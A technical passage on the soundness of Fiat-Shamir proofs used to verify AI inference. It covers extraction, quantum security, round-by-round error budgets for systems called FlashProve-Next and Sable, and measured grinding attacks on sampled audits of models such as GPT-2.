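The client needs assurance that the provider has a matching trace. Knowledge soundness provides this assurance. It requires an efficient algorithm, called the extractor, that can obtain the trace from any prover that convinces the verifier noticeably more often than a small threshold, called the knowledge error. The extractor exists only in the security proof, where it can do things a real verifier cannot, such as restart the prover or watch its hash queries. If it can obtain a complete trace from the prover, the prover must have had one.

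Even then, the guarantee is only that the provider has a compliant trace. The provider could send the reply first and compute the trace afterwards. Song accepts this because producing a compliant trace later takes at least as much computation as honest inference, so the provider would save nothing.

### Extraction by rewinding

The older kind of extractor makes the prover answer two challenges for the same first message. Fiat and Shamir's smart card shows why this is enough. Suppose the card holds a single secret $s$ with $s^2v=1$ and has sent $x$. If the challenge bit is 0, a valid answer $y_0$ satisfies $y_0^2=x$. If the bit is 1, a valid answer $y_1$ satisfies $y_1^2v=x$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

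$$\left(\frac{y_1}{y_0}\right)^2 v=1,$$

so anyone who has both answers can compute a number that works as the secret.

With the transform, the prover receives only one challenge for each first message. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern showed in 1996 how to get a second challenge for the same first message.

1. Run the prover and answer its hash queries at random. Suppose it produces a valid proof whose challenge came from query $j$.
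2. Restart the prover with the same internal randomness and the same answers to all queries before $j$. It then makes query $j$ exactly as before, with the same first message.
3. Answer query $j$ and all later ones with fresh random values.
4. If the prover again produces a valid proof based on query $j$, and the new challenge differs from the old one, the two proofs contain two answers to one first message.

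The forking lemma says how often this works. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the prover succeeds, and $\alpha_j$ the probability that it succeeds with a proof based on query $j$. Both runs succeed on query $j$ with probability at least $\alpha_j^2$, and the sum of these squares over $Q$ queries is at least $\alpha^2/Q$. Subtracting the chance that the two challenges coincide, where $|C|$ is the number of possible challenges, gives

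$$\Pr[\text{two usable answers}]\;\ge\;\alpha\left(\frac{\alpha}{Q}-\frac{1}{|C|}\right).$$

For a prover that always succeeds but makes $2^{40}$ queries, the lemma guarantees two usable answers only about once in $2^{40}$ attempts. This loss comes from the method of proof and does not correspond to a known attack, but a designer who wants the theorem to apply still has to choose parameters large enough to offset it.

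Two answers are rarely enough to recover a trace. In the seven-block audit, each proof reveals two blocks. Any given block is missing from 15 of the 21 possible pairs, so 16 different pairs are sure to cover all seven blocks. An extractor that keeps restarting the prover until it has 16 usable answers needs about $15Q$ runs on average. With $Q=2^{64}$, that is nearly $2^{68}$ runs, so successful extraction is weak evidence of what the provider itself could have held.

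### Extraction from the hash queries

When the commitments are hash trees, the extractor can get the trace without restarting the prover. In the random oracle model, a prover can build a tree only by querying the oracle, so the extractor can read the data from those queries. Song uses this kind of extractor for FlashProve-Next.

Suppose a prover submits the root of the eight boundary sets. The extractor searches the list of queries for one that output this root. That query's input contains the two hashes below the root, $h_{0123}$ and $h_{4567}$. The extractor repeats this search for each hash until it reaches $u_0,\dots,u_7$. If a leaf does not appear in the list, the prover never hashed it and is very unlikely to be able to open it later, so the extractor marks it as missing.

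The search can fail if two inputs give the same output, or if the prover put a string into the tree before the oracle returned it. Song also allows for collisions inside the sponge. With $2^{80}$ hash calls there are about $2^{160}$ pairs. One call can contain almost $2^9$ hashes, and there are about $2^{256}$ possible outputs, so the total probability of failure is less than $2^{-86}$.

What makes this useful is that the extractor can do its search at the moment the prover asks for a challenge. At that point the list already determines which blocks are wrong or missing. The counting proof then goes through with "the statement is false" replaced by "the trace in the list has too many bad blocks". For an audit with one challenge and hashes of this size, the verifier accepts such a trace with probability at most

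$$(Q+1)\,\varepsilon+2^{-86}.$$

The loss is again a factor of $Q+1$, with no squared probability and no $15Q$ restarts.

This use of the queries also explains why the August draft by Orrù requires an efficient way to turn the encoded bytes back into messages. Only the extractor does this on the hash input, never the prover or the verifier. The draft puts the loss in knowledge soundness at the square of the number of queries, which may be less serious than it sounds. Such a term often comes from collisions. There are about $2^{127}$ pairs among $2^{64}$ queries, and if each pair collides in a 256-bit capacity with probability $2^{-256}$, the total is about $2^{-129}$.

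FlashProve-Next needs one more assumption. If the provider opened leaves of the trace in public, anyone could see which positions the challenge had selected, which would reveal something about the hidden computation. The provider therefore checks the openings inside the cryptographic proof, using Poseidon2, a hash function that suits the arithmetic of such proofs. But a proof can check only a concrete formula, and a random oracle has none. Song therefore has to assume that every Poseidon2 value in an extracted trace came from a computation that the extractor could observe before the challenge. Song says that every system that hashes inside the proof and extracts outside it relies on this heuristic. Committing to the entire trace in another way would remove the assumption for the trace but not for the model's weights, and the overhead would grow with the trace's length.

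### Provers with quantum computers

The arguments so far assume that the prover queries one input at a time. A quantum computer can evaluate a hash function on a superposition of many inputs, so the quantum random oracle model allows such queries. The security proofs rely on reading the prover's queries, but reading a query in superposition means measuring it, which generally changes the state. Liu and Zhandry explain that a prover could test for this change and refuse to continue. An extractor therefore cannot simply record the queries, and an attacker cannot safely pick one to forward to a live verifier.

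In *The Fiat-Shamir Transformation in a Quantum World*, Dagdelen, Fischlin and Gagliardoni (2013) concluded that a quantum security proof was "presumably hard" to find. For a large class of identification schemes, they ruled out extractors that treat the prover as a black box, but only those that never measure the prover's queries.

Don and colleagues found in 2019 that measuring just one of a prover's $q$ queries reduces its chance of success by at most a factor of order $q^2$. Their method picks a query, or the prover's final output, at random, measures it, and sends the result to a live verifier as the first message. It then changes the oracle to answer this message with the verifier's challenge, starting from either the measured query or the next one, depending on a coin flip. Liu and Zhandry posted a similar theorem a few days later, with a loss of order $q^9$. They used an oracle that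 keeps a superposition of tables instead of the classical model's single table.

In a follow-up, Don, Fehr and Majenz (2020), in *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0*, reduced the loss to exactly $(2q+1)^2$. For one challenge, a quantum prover therefore succeeds with probability at most

$$(2q+1)^2\,\varepsilon .$$

They also showed that this bound is close to the best possible, using an attack based on Grover's algorithm, a quantum method that searches $N$ possibilities in about $\sqrt N$ steps. Because the quantum bound grows with the square of the number of queries, it requires a much smaller $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=2^{-128}$ and $2^{64}$ queries, the classical bound was $2^{-64}$, but the quantum bound is 4, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the final error at $2^{-40}$ against $2^{64}$ quantum queries would require $\varepsilon$ to be about $2^{-170}$ instead of $2^{-104}$.

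These theorems carry security over from the live protocol, so the live protocol must itself be secure against quantum provers. Against such provers, an extractor that needs two answers to the same first message may fail, because measuring the first answer may ruin the state it needs for the second run. Liu and Zhandry show that extraction works again if the protocol is also *collapsing*, which roughly means that the prover cannot tell whether someone has measured its answer. For protocols built on hash commitments, this can place a requirement on the hash function. Don and colleagues, for example, assume a collapsing hash when they prove one such signature scheme secure.

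For inference proofs, the quantum case remains largely open. The August draft by Orrù guarantees security against quantum provers only if the interactive protocol meets a stronger condition than ordinary soundness, and with a loss that is more than quadratic. Song models the challenge hash as a classical oracle and makes no claim of security in the quantum model. The extractor for FlashProve-Next reads a list of ordinary queries, and no such list exists when queries are made in superposition. The parameters are also classical. For a single challenge with an error of $2^{-104}$, the quantum bound stays below $2^{-40}$ only up to about $2^{31}$ queries. At Song's default setting, each additional sample halves the error, so covering $2^{64}$ quantum queries at that one challenge would take about 66 more samples from each pool than the present 105.

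## Why protocols with many rounds need a stronger condition

In Fiat and Shamir's smart card scheme with a single secret, the card reader sends one random bit per round. An impostor without the secret can prepare for either value of the bit but not both, so it passes one round with probability 1/2. If forty rounds are run one after another, it passes all of them with probability $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion.

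Now let a hash of the conversation so far supply each bit. The impostor can proceed as follows.

1. Guess the bit for round 1, choose $y$, and compute the $x$ that makes $y$ a valid answer to that bit.
2. Hash the conversation up to $x$. If the resulting bit differs from the guess, choose another $y$ and hash again.
3. When the bit matches, keep the round and move on to the next one.

Each attempt works half the time, so a round takes two attempts on average and the whole forgery takes about 80. An impostor limited to 120 hashes per forgery fails only about once in 10,000 forgeries.

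A live reader prevents this because it sends only one bit per round. If the bit for round 30 is wrong, the session fails, and the impostor must start again from round 1. Offline, the impostor can return to just before round 30 as often as it likes and keep the 29 rounds it has already won. Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa and Nicholas Spooner called this power state restoration in *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2016). They showed that a protocol stays sound after the transform if it withstands a prover that can reset a live verifier to any earlier point and receive fresh randomness.

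Fiat and Shamir's signature avoids the problem because a single hash supplies all forty bits, so one wrong bit makes the whole attempt fail. Between these extremes, the work needed to cheat depends on how the protocol divides the forty bits among its rounds, although the error against a live verifier is always $2^{-40}$.

| Rounds | Bits per round | Average number of hashes needed to cheat |
|---|---|---|
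| 1 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 10 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 4 | 160 |
| 40 | 1 | 80 |

More generally, a cheater who can compute $Q$ hashes can use $Q/\mu$ of them on each of $\mu$ rounds. If the error of each round is small, this multiplies the chance of winning that round by about $Q/\mu$, and the chance of winning all of them by about $(Q/\mu)^\mu$. With one challenge, the transform multiplied the error by only $Q+1$. A protocol with many rounds can therefore be unsafe to transform even if its error against a live verifier is small.

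### Doomed transcripts

Sumcheck also has many rounds, but retrying helps a cheater much less because the chance of a lucky challenge is small in every round. One lucky challenge is enough to cheat, so the live error is at most the sum of these small probabilities. The live error of the forty-round protocol is instead a product of large probabilities, because a cheater must be lucky in every round.

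In the earlier example modulo 101, the prover claimed a sum of 20 when the true sum was 18, and sent $10X+5$ in place of the true message $8X+5$. These lines cross only at $X=0$. A challenge of 0 would have left the prover with a true claim that it could prove honestly, but any of the other 100 challenges leaves it with a false one. The prover can hash again with a different line, such as $12X+4$, which crosses the true line only at $X=76$. That attempt also succeeds with probability 1/101, and earlier failures do not improve its chances.

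*Fiat–Shamir: From Practice to Theory* (Canetti et al., 2019) formally defines this property. A protocol has round-by-round soundness with error $\varepsilon$ if one can label every partial transcript as doomed or not doomed so that three conditions hold.

- If the statement is false, the transcript is doomed at the start.
- If a transcript is doomed, then whatever the prover sends next, the following challenge makes it not doomed with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
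- The verifier rejects every complete transcript that is doomed.

The labels are used only in the security proof, so nobody has to be able to compute them. In sumcheck, a transcript is doomed if its current claim is false. When the prover's messages are polynomials of degree $d$ over a field $F$, the error is $d/|F|$ per round, because two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than $d$ points.

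No choice of labels gives the forty-round protocol a small round-by-round error. If an impostor guesses every bit correctly, its transcript is doomed at the start and not doomed at the end, so the label must change in some round. The impostor had a 1/2 chance of guessing that round's bit correctly, so the error is at least 1/2.

For a protocol that satisfies the definition, let $Q$ count all hash queries that produce challenges, including those of the verifier. The counting argument for a single challenge then carries over, with a change of label in place of a favourable challenge. Each query fixes the transcript up to that point, and with it the label, before the oracle answers. If the verifier accepts a false statement, the transcript was doomed at the start and not doomed at the end, so the answer to one of the queries must have changed the label. Each answer does so with probability at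 most $\varepsilon$, and therefore

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts a false statement}]\;\le\;Q\,\varepsilon .$$

This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. For sumcheck with messages of degree 2 in a field of $2^{192}$ elements, $2^{64}$ queries give a bound of $2^{-127}$, whether the proof has one round or 1,600, the number for the 64-layer model discussed earlier.

### When extra copies help less than expected

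Thomas Attema, Serge Fehr and Michael Klooß reached a similar conclusion from a different condition in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs* (2022). Two answers to the same first message reveal the smart card's secret, but in a protocol with several rounds, an extractor may need a tree of transcripts, with several different challenges after the first message, several more after each reply, and so on. If every such tree reveals the witness (the secret data the prover claims to have), the transform multiplies the knowledge error by at most $Q+1$, however many rounds there are.

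They also found that this fails for a common construction. Designers often reduce a protocol's error by running several copies in parallel, with each hash supplying the challenges for all copies. When the protocol has several rounds, a cheater can attack a different group of copies in each round.

Suppose a prover runs 20 copies of the two-round sumcheck modulo 101. A live verifier accepts a false claim with probability about $2^{-113}$, because a cheater needs a favourable challenge in at least one round of every copy. After the transform, the cheater can retry its first messages until 11 copies get favourable challenges, which takes about $2^{56}$ hashes. It then keeps those messages and retries the second round until the other nine copies get them too, which takes about $2^{60}$ hashes. The 20 copies give about 60 bits of security instead of 113. A designer working in a small field has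 to make every round strong enough by itself, either by drawing more challenges within the round or drawing them from a larger field.

### The error budget of FlashProve-Next

A proof of inference contains several kinds of challenge. In FlashProve-Next, the first selects the parts of the trace to check, and the later ones test those parts. A cheater can retry the later challenges as well as the selection. Bounding the chance of success for a fixed first message and selection, then multiplying by the number of selections the cheater can try, therefore leaves out some of the retries.

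Song explains why this is wrong. The cheater can obtain one selection with a single query and use its remaining queries on the challenges that follow. In the forty-round protocol, a live impostor succeeds with probability at most $2^{-40}$ for any fixed first message, so multiplying by 80 first messages would give a bound of about $2^{-34}$. But the impostor described above succeeds within 80 hashes more than half the time.

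Song therefore uses the round-by-round argument, and its definition of "doomed" changes during the proof. Before the selection, a transcript is doomed if the trace that the extractor reads from the hash queries contains more than the permitted share of errors. After the selection, it is doomed if any selected check is false. While the prover justifies the weights it used, it is doomed if a claimed weight value disagrees with the published commitment. From then on, it is doomed if the claim left by the latest reduction is false.

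Several of the tightest errors come from opening committed data at random positions. To commit to a list of values, the prover encodes it as a longer codeword and puts the codeword in a hash tree. Any two different codewords differ in most positions, so data that is not close to any codeword, or belongs to the wrong one, is likely to fail at a random position. Opening more positions reduces the error but makes the proof larger. The main entries in Song's budget follow.

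| What the challenge determines | Probability of rescuing a doomed transcript |
|---|---|
| Parts of the trace to check | $0.5^{105}=2^{-105}$, plus a bias of at most $2^{-107}$ |
| Positions in the encoded weights | $0.55^{123}\approx2^{-106.1}$ |
| Positions in the encoded attention history | $0.76^{268}\approx2^{-106.1}$ |
| Positions in the other polynomial commitments | $0.645^{168}\approx2^{-106}$ |
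| Random numbers for a table lookup | less than $2^{-140}$ |
| Random number for folding a codeword to half its length | at most $2^{-149}$ |
| Evaluation point in a sumcheck round of degree $d$ | about $d/2^{192}$ |

The theorem then bounds the probability that a provider ever gets a bad reply accepted by

$$\Delta+Q\,\bar\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the largest error of any round and $\Delta$ covers failures of the extractor. Song divides the target of $2^{-40}$ among the possible failures. With $2^{64}$ queries, the selection of checks uses half of it, or $2^{-41}$. A quarter covers the selection's bias and the errors of the other rounds, so each of those must stay below $2^{-106}$. The remaining quarter is for the extractor.

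One round can test hundreds of claims with a single shared challenge without multiplying the error. The transcript stays doomed as long as any claim is false, so it stops being doomed only if the challenge makes every false claim true at once. The probability of that is at most the probability of making any particular false claim true.

### Choosing a field that is large enough

Each challenge in FlashProve-Next consists of three numbers modulo a prime of about $2^{64}$ because of the limit of $2^{-106}$ per round. If each challenge were a single such number, even a sumcheck round with linear polynomials would have an error of $2^{-64}$, and $2^{64}$ queries would leave no guarantee. A challenge made of two numbers would come from a field of about $2^{128}$ elements, which is enough for sumcheck but not for large lookups.

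Suppose a table has rows $(a,b)$ and the prover must show that each pair it used is one of them. Comparing single numbers takes less computation than comparing pairs, so the protocol draws a random $\gamma$ and replaces each pair by $a+\gamma b$. A false pair, meaning one that is not in the table, usually gives a number that matches no row. But each row can have one bad value of $\gamma$, at which it gives the same number as the false pair. A table with a billion rows can therefore have up to a billion bad values. If rows have $w$ entries and are compressed by powers of $\gamma$, each row can have up to $w-1$ bad values, and Song constructs a case that reaches this maximum.

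FlashProve-Next lists the blocks of the computation and their costs in such a table, and its count of bad values is about $2^{31.8}$. In a field of $2^{128}$ elements, the error would be about $2^{-96}$, and $2^{64}$ queries would raise it to $2^{-32}$, well above the target. Three numbers form a cubic extension field of about $2^{192}$ elements, where the same table contributes an error of about $2^{-160}$. The limit of $2^{-106}$ allows up to $2^{85}$ bad values in this field, but fewer than $2^{22}$ in the smaller one.

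### The error budget of Sable

Solberg reports a round-by-round error of $2^{-103.4}$ for Sable, which proves every step of an integer model instead of a sample of them. In this analysis, a transcript is doomed if any claim in it is false for the committed data. One proof for 4,096 tokens draws about 510,000 challenges, and the bound applies to each of them separately. With $2^{64}$ hash queries, the total error is about $2^{-39.4}$, or one in 700 billion.

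Sable has the same difficulty with lookups but uses a smaller field for most challenges, with about $2^{124}$ elements. It keeps the error down to $2^{-92.9}$ by splitting the lookups into chunks of at most $2^{30}$ and drawing a separate random coefficient for each entry of a row. The number of chunks does not affect this error, because a doomed transcript stops being doomed only if the test fails to detect the false lookup in the particular chunk that contains it.

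The chunks are also necessary because Sable counts how often each table row occurs modulo a prime of about $2^{31}$. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about $7\times10^{11}$ lookups, over 300 times that prime. If Sable counted them all together, a prover could repeat a false value exactly as many times as the prime, and the count for that value would be zero.

The largest error comes from the positions at which the prover opens its codewords. Sable opens 153 positions, and each misses a bad codeword with probability at most about 0.717, so all of them miss it with probability at most about $2^{-73.4}$. This is 30 bits short of the reported figure, and Sable makes up the difference with proof of work.

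### Proof of work inside a proof

Sable's prover must solve a puzzle, which takes about $2^{30}$ hashes, before it may draw the 153 positions. In a typical puzzle of this kind, the prover must find a number, called a nonce, that makes the hash of the transcript and the nonce begin with 30 zero bits. The prover tries nonces until one works, then adds that nonce to the transcript and derives the positions. The verifier can check the nonce with one hash.

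An honest prover solves the puzzle once, which takes about a second at a billion hashes a second, compared with 92.5 seconds for the whole proof. To get different positions, a cheater must change an earlier message or the nonce and then solve the puzzle again. With $2^{64}$ hashes it gets only about $2^{34}$ attempts, each of which succeeds with probability $2^{-73.4}$, so its overall chance of success is again $2^{-39.4}$.

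The 30 bits thus add work to each attempt but leave its chance of success unchanged. They improve the bound only if the query budget includes the hashes spent on puzzles. A cheater that made $2^{64}$ attempts at the positions would need about $2^{94}$ hashes, and the bound on its chance of success would be only $2^{-9.4}$. When a live verifier supplies the positions, the puzzle adds nothing to the soundness of a single session.

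Designers use proof of work because it adds less to the proof than opening more positions would. Each position in Sable contributes about 0.48 bits of security, so replacing the 30-bit puzzle would take 63 more positions, an increase of about 40%. The prover must open every committed column at each position, and the proof for 4,096 tokens is already 134.8 MiB.

A puzzle protects only the challenge that follows it. Sable has another puzzle, of 11 bits, before the random numbers for its lookups, which lowers the lookup error from $2^{-92.9}$ to $2^{-103.9}$. Putting a 30-bit puzzle before each of the 510,000 challenges would take an honest prover more than six days at a billion hashes a second. Small puzzles also can't repair a protocol with weak rounds. With a 10-bit puzzle in every round of the smart-card example, cheating would still take only about 82,000 hashes, up from 80.

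The two systems end up with almost the same bound, but it applies to different claims.

| | FlashProve-Next | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the field for most challenges | $2^{192}$ | $2^{124}$ |
| Largest error in one round | about $2^{-105}$ | $2^{-103.4}$ |
| Proof of work included in the error budget | none | 30 bits and 11 bits |
| Bound with $2^{64}$ queries | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-39.4}$ |
| False claims covered by default | at least half of the computation in some pool, or half of the tokens, is wrong | any deviation from the integer model |

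Sable's guarantee covers even a single wrong rounding step, but only in the integer model. FlashProve-Next instead checks the floating-point computation that the provider serves.

### How much of the argument is proved

The figures for opened positions depend on theorems about codes. Sable's codewords are twice as long as the data, and two different codewords disagree in at least half of their positions, so at most one codeword can differ from a given word in fewer than a quarter of its positions. Proofs that stay within this limit, called unique decoding, are simpler but guarantee only that a check of one random position misses a bad word with probability at most 0.75. Solberg's figure of 0.717 comes from the list-decoding regime, where several codewords may be close to the same word.

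Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers Sable's exact combination of list decoding, codewords of different lengths and two folding steps at a time. The paper fills this gap by combining known results round by round, and its error term for that step, about $2^{-163.6}$, leaves a wide margin. With the unique-decoding figure of 0.75, the same 153 positions and 30-bit puzzle would give $2^{-93.5}$, and the bound for $2^{64}$ queries would rise to about $2^{-29.5}$. That is less than one in 700 million, but about a thousand times weaker than the reported bound.

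Song stays within unique decoding for the budget above, but not every measured proof meets that budget. The full proof of a reply from the small model Qwen3-0.6B used 150 positions because it predates the increase to 168. By the same formula, its error at that challenge was about $2^{-95}$, which gives a bound of only about $2^{-31}$ against $2^{64}$ queries. A later, faster prover uses longer codewords, for which each position misses with probability 9/16. With 100 positions, the unique-decoding error is $2^{-83}$ and the bound is $2^{-19}$. With 72 positions, the minimum its verifier accepts, the error is $2^{-60}$ and the bound gives no guarantee. Song relies on a provisional list-decoding analysis for those settings. Closing the gap should take little extra time, since a run with 128 positions reached $2^{-106}$ and took 450 seconds on the GPU, compared with 461 seconds for 100 positions.

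Song wrote parts of the reasoning in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each logical step by computer. Lean checked the error of a sumcheck round, the count of bad values in a lookup, the arithmetic behind the parameters, and the counting argument that leads to $Q\bar\varepsilon$. One can replace $Q\bar\varepsilon$ by a sum in which each query contributes the error of its own round. The work in Lean showed that this bound must use the expected value of the sum, which is random because the prover decides during the attack which round to query next.

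The Lean theorem still assumes that the polynomial commitment is sound in every round and that the extractor can see the relevant hash queries. It also describes the constraints abstractly, and nobody has yet formally proved that the program that builds them matches that description. An error in the program could let a false computation satisfy every constraint, in which case the transcript would never be doomed and the small soundness error in each round would not matter.

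Solberg found an error of this kind while developing Sable. One rounding rule accepted false values because its equation held modulo the prime but not for ordinary integers. A randomised search found such values, and Solberg added a bound that excludes them. Sable's theorem also requires the committed weights to lie within a fixed range. Anyone can check this for an open model, but for a closed model the untrusted provider computes the commitment, and Solberg has not built the one-time proof that would establish the range.

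FlashProve, from Anthropic, also has a machine-checked protocol. Alessandro Chiesa co-wrote both FlashProve and the 2016 paper on state restoration. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's soundness, completeness and zero knowledge in Lean, but tested the C++ and CUDA programs instead of proving them correct. Song says the formal result covers single requests, and that zero knowledge for batches has yet to be formalised. The soundness theorem's guarantee also depends on the policy in use. By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule than being the top choice.

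## Searching for a favourable challenge when only part of the work is checked

In the proofs described so far, a false claim has only a tiny chance of surviving any one challenge, so a cheating provider would need to compute an impractical number of hashes. But when an audit samples only a few blocks, most of the possible samples miss the false ones. A provider that derives its own sample from a hash can keep changing its commitment until the sample misses the false blocks, a search cryptographers call grinding.

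### The odds of missing every bad part

Suppose $M$ parts of a trace are open to sampling, $b$ of them are bad, and the audit checks $s$ different parts chosen at random. The first part drawn is good with probability $(M-b)/M$. If it is good, $M-b-1$ good parts remain among $M-1$, and so on. The chance that all $s$ parts are good is

$$q=\frac{M-b}{M}\cdot\frac{M-b-1}{M-1}\cdots\frac{M-b-s+1}{M-s+1}=\binom{M-b}{s}\Big/\binom{M}{s}.$$

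With $M=25$, $b=2$ and $s=3$, this is $\frac{23}{25}\cdot\frac{22}{24}\cdot\frac{21}{23}=0.77$, so a live verifier catches the fraud 23% of the time.

A provider that derives the sample itself gets a fresh draw with every new commitment. Let $A$ be the average number of attempts it needs to get a favourable sample. The first attempt fails with probability $1-q$, in which case the provider still needs $A$ more attempts on average. So $A=1+(1-q)A$, which gives $A=1/q$, or 1.3 attempts in the example. Requiring a proof-of-work puzzle before each draw would barely slow a cheating provider compared with an honest one, since the cheating provider would solve 1.3 puzzles on average and the honest provider would solve one.

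If only one part is bad, the formula becomes $q=1-s/M$, which is zero only when every part is checked. Checking 24 of the 25 parts still misses the bad one with probability 1/25, so grinding succeeds after 25 attempts on average.

Lim and Yong timed audits at five strengths on one TinyLlama trace. The audit always checks two of the 47 chunks and samples from the other 45. The last two columns of the table below show the formula's results for a single false chunk.

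| Chunks sampled | Time to commit and prove | Chance that a live audit catches the false chunk | Average attempts when grinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 4.4% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 11.1% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 22.2% | 1.29 |
| 45 | 1,256.1 s | 100% | no attempt succeeds |

Stronger proofs for the selected chunks would not improve these odds, because the false chunk is not among them. The polynomial commitments in the previous section avoid this problem by encoding data so that any two codewords differ in most positions. A raw trace is not encoded this way, so one false chunk affects only one of the positions an auditor might draw.

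### A measured attack on GPT-2

Lim and Yong's system follows the pattern of the seven-block audit and uses a hash to select the chunks. Neighbouring chunks share one boundary commitment, so the output of one chunk cannot differ from the input of the next. The transcript absorbs all of these commitments and, optionally, an external random value before the hash selects any chunks.

This system splits GPT-2 into 27 chunks, 25 of which can be sampled. Lim and Yong took an honest trace and replaced the values at one boundary with made-up ones. This makes two chunks false, the one that should have produced the values and the one that uses them. The attacker then changes the made-up values and commits again until the sample avoids both chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop because it repeats only the commitment, without running the model. Lim and Yong ran 200 trials at each setting.

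| Chunks sampled | Chance that a live audit catches the fraud | Expected attempts, $1/q$ | Measured average | Longest of 200 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 |

The measured averages are slightly above $1/q$, but the difference is small enough to be explained by chance. The longest search took a fifth of a second, while running GPT-2 took 6.71 seconds.

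As a control, Lim and Yong kept one set of commitments and drew samples with 2,000 different outside values. The samples missed both false chunks in 91.2%, 75.5%, 61.7% and 33.9% of cases, close to the predicted 92%, 77%, 63.3% and 35%. An outside value therefore restores the detection odds of a live audit, as long as the provider can't try several values.

A provider that falsifies only one boundary saves almost nothing, because it still computes everything else honestly. A fraud that saves real money would make many chunks false, which makes it easier to detect, but if the sample is small the provider can still find a challenge that misses them all. If 12 of the 25 chunks are false, three samples miss them all with probability 0.12, so the provider needs about eight attempts on average. With ten samples it needs about 11,400, which take less than two and a half minutes at the measured speed.

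Lim and Yong also ran the system once on Llama-2-70B, using a machine with two terabytes of memory and no GPU. Registering the model took 5.4 hours and inference took 13.5 hours. Committing to all 163 chunks and proving five of them took another 21 minutes. Verification took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. Three of the five proved chunks were sampled at random from 161 candidates, so a live audit would catch a single false chunk with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. By their calculation, a grinding provider would need an average of 1.019 attempts to hide one false chunk and 1.038 to hide two. The same formula gives an average of only eight attempts even if 80 of the 161 chunks are false. They did not run the attack at this size.

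The 70B run shows that sampled proofs are feasible for a large model, but it used the schedule without an outside value, and the attack defeats that schedule. The prototype also generated the parameters of its commitment scheme locally, so whoever ran it could know a secret that would let them break the commitments.

A low chance of detection can still deter a provider that cannot grind. If the provider repeats the same fraud, a 3/161 chance of detection per audit grows to 50% after 37 independent audits and 95% after 160. To deter fraud on a single request, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. Lim and Yong calculate that the penalty must be more than 54 times the gain if the auditor checks every request, and 537 times if it checks one in ten. No penalty is large enough to deter a provider that can grind, because the chance of detection is practically zero.

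### One sample for twelve requests

Most of the proving time in this system depends on the size of the weights, not the number of tokens. Increasing TinyLlama's context from 8 to 16 tokens raised the time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Lim and Yong therefore pack several requests into one long trace, with a mask that stops each request from reading the others, and prove them together. Twelve packed requests took 181.9 seconds. At 99 seconds each, twelve separate proofs would take 1,188 seconds, about 6.5 times as long.

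All twelve requests share one sample, which in these runs was two random chunks out of 45. If the provider falsifies the same chunk in all twelve requests, twelve separate audits would each have a 4.4% chance of catching it, and together a 42% chance. The packed audit samples only once, so its chance stays at 4.4%. Lim and Yong therefore warn that multiplying the number of requests by the detection rate overstates the deterrent. Grinding also takes less computation per request, since one successful search covers the whole batch.

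Another experiment simulated a service that returned answers first and proofs later. In one batch the provider changed a token after constructing the proof, and the verifier rejected it. This tests whether the proof is tied to the answer. It does not test resistance to grinding, in which the provider falsifies the trace before committing to it.

### Choosing layers by hashing their commitments

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a model into separately provable layers, so an auditor with a small budget can verify only some of them. The auditor can choose the layers with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's output is to a layer's weights. Verifying half of GPT-2's layers this way covers 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for random selection. But a provider that knows the scores can work out which layers the auditor will skip.

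Wang therefore requires the auditor to choose the set of layers only after the provider has committed to every boundary, and advises deriving the set from a hash of those published commitments. This way, the provider does not know the set when it first commits, and outsiders can recompute the set to check that the auditor did not choose it to suit the provider.

When a hash of the provider's commitments selects which parts are checked, the provider can commit again until the selection misses a false part. GPT-2 has 14 parts in NanoZK: 12 layers, the embedding and the output head. If the hash selects seven of them, it misses a single false part half the time, so the provider needs two attempts on average. Wang calculates that $r$ independent audits of a share $f$ of the layers detect tampering with probability at least $1-(1-f)^r$. This bound holds when the provider cannot redraw the sample,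 but here it can do so by committing again.

Each attempt is also cheaper than in the GPT-2 experiment. To keep the activations secret, NanoZK computes each boundary commitment as

$$B=\langle h,\mathbf G\rangle+rU,$$

where $h$ stands for the activations, $\mathbf G$ and $U$ are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and $r$ is a random number that hides $h$. If the provider adds $U$ to $B$, it gets a valid commitment to the same activations with $r+1$ in place of $r$. One addition and a little hashing thus produce a new sample. Lim and Yong's prototype does not hide its activations, so their attacker had to alter the made-up values and commit to them afresh. The randomness that protects privacy also gives a cheating provider a cheap way to redraw.

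In NanoZK, the provider generates a proof for every layer even when the auditor verifies only some of them, so an auditor that keeps all the proofs can check the rest later. Lim and Yong's system lacks this safeguard because its provider generates no proofs for the unselected chunks. A verifier can request proofs for them later under the same commitments, but only if the provider has kept the trace and agrees to cooperate.

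### Taking enough samples to make grinding impractical

A hash can safely choose the sample if the sample is large enough. Suppose a share $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, and each of $k$ independent draws selects a part with probability proportional to its cost. All the draws miss the bad share with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. A provider with $Q$ attempts then succeeds with probability at most $Q(1-\sigma)^k$. Keeping this below a target $\varepsilon$ requires

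$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-\sigma)}.$$

For $Q=2^{64}$, $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the formula gives 104. FlashProve-Next uses 105, because Song reserves half of $\varepsilon$ for other kinds of failure.

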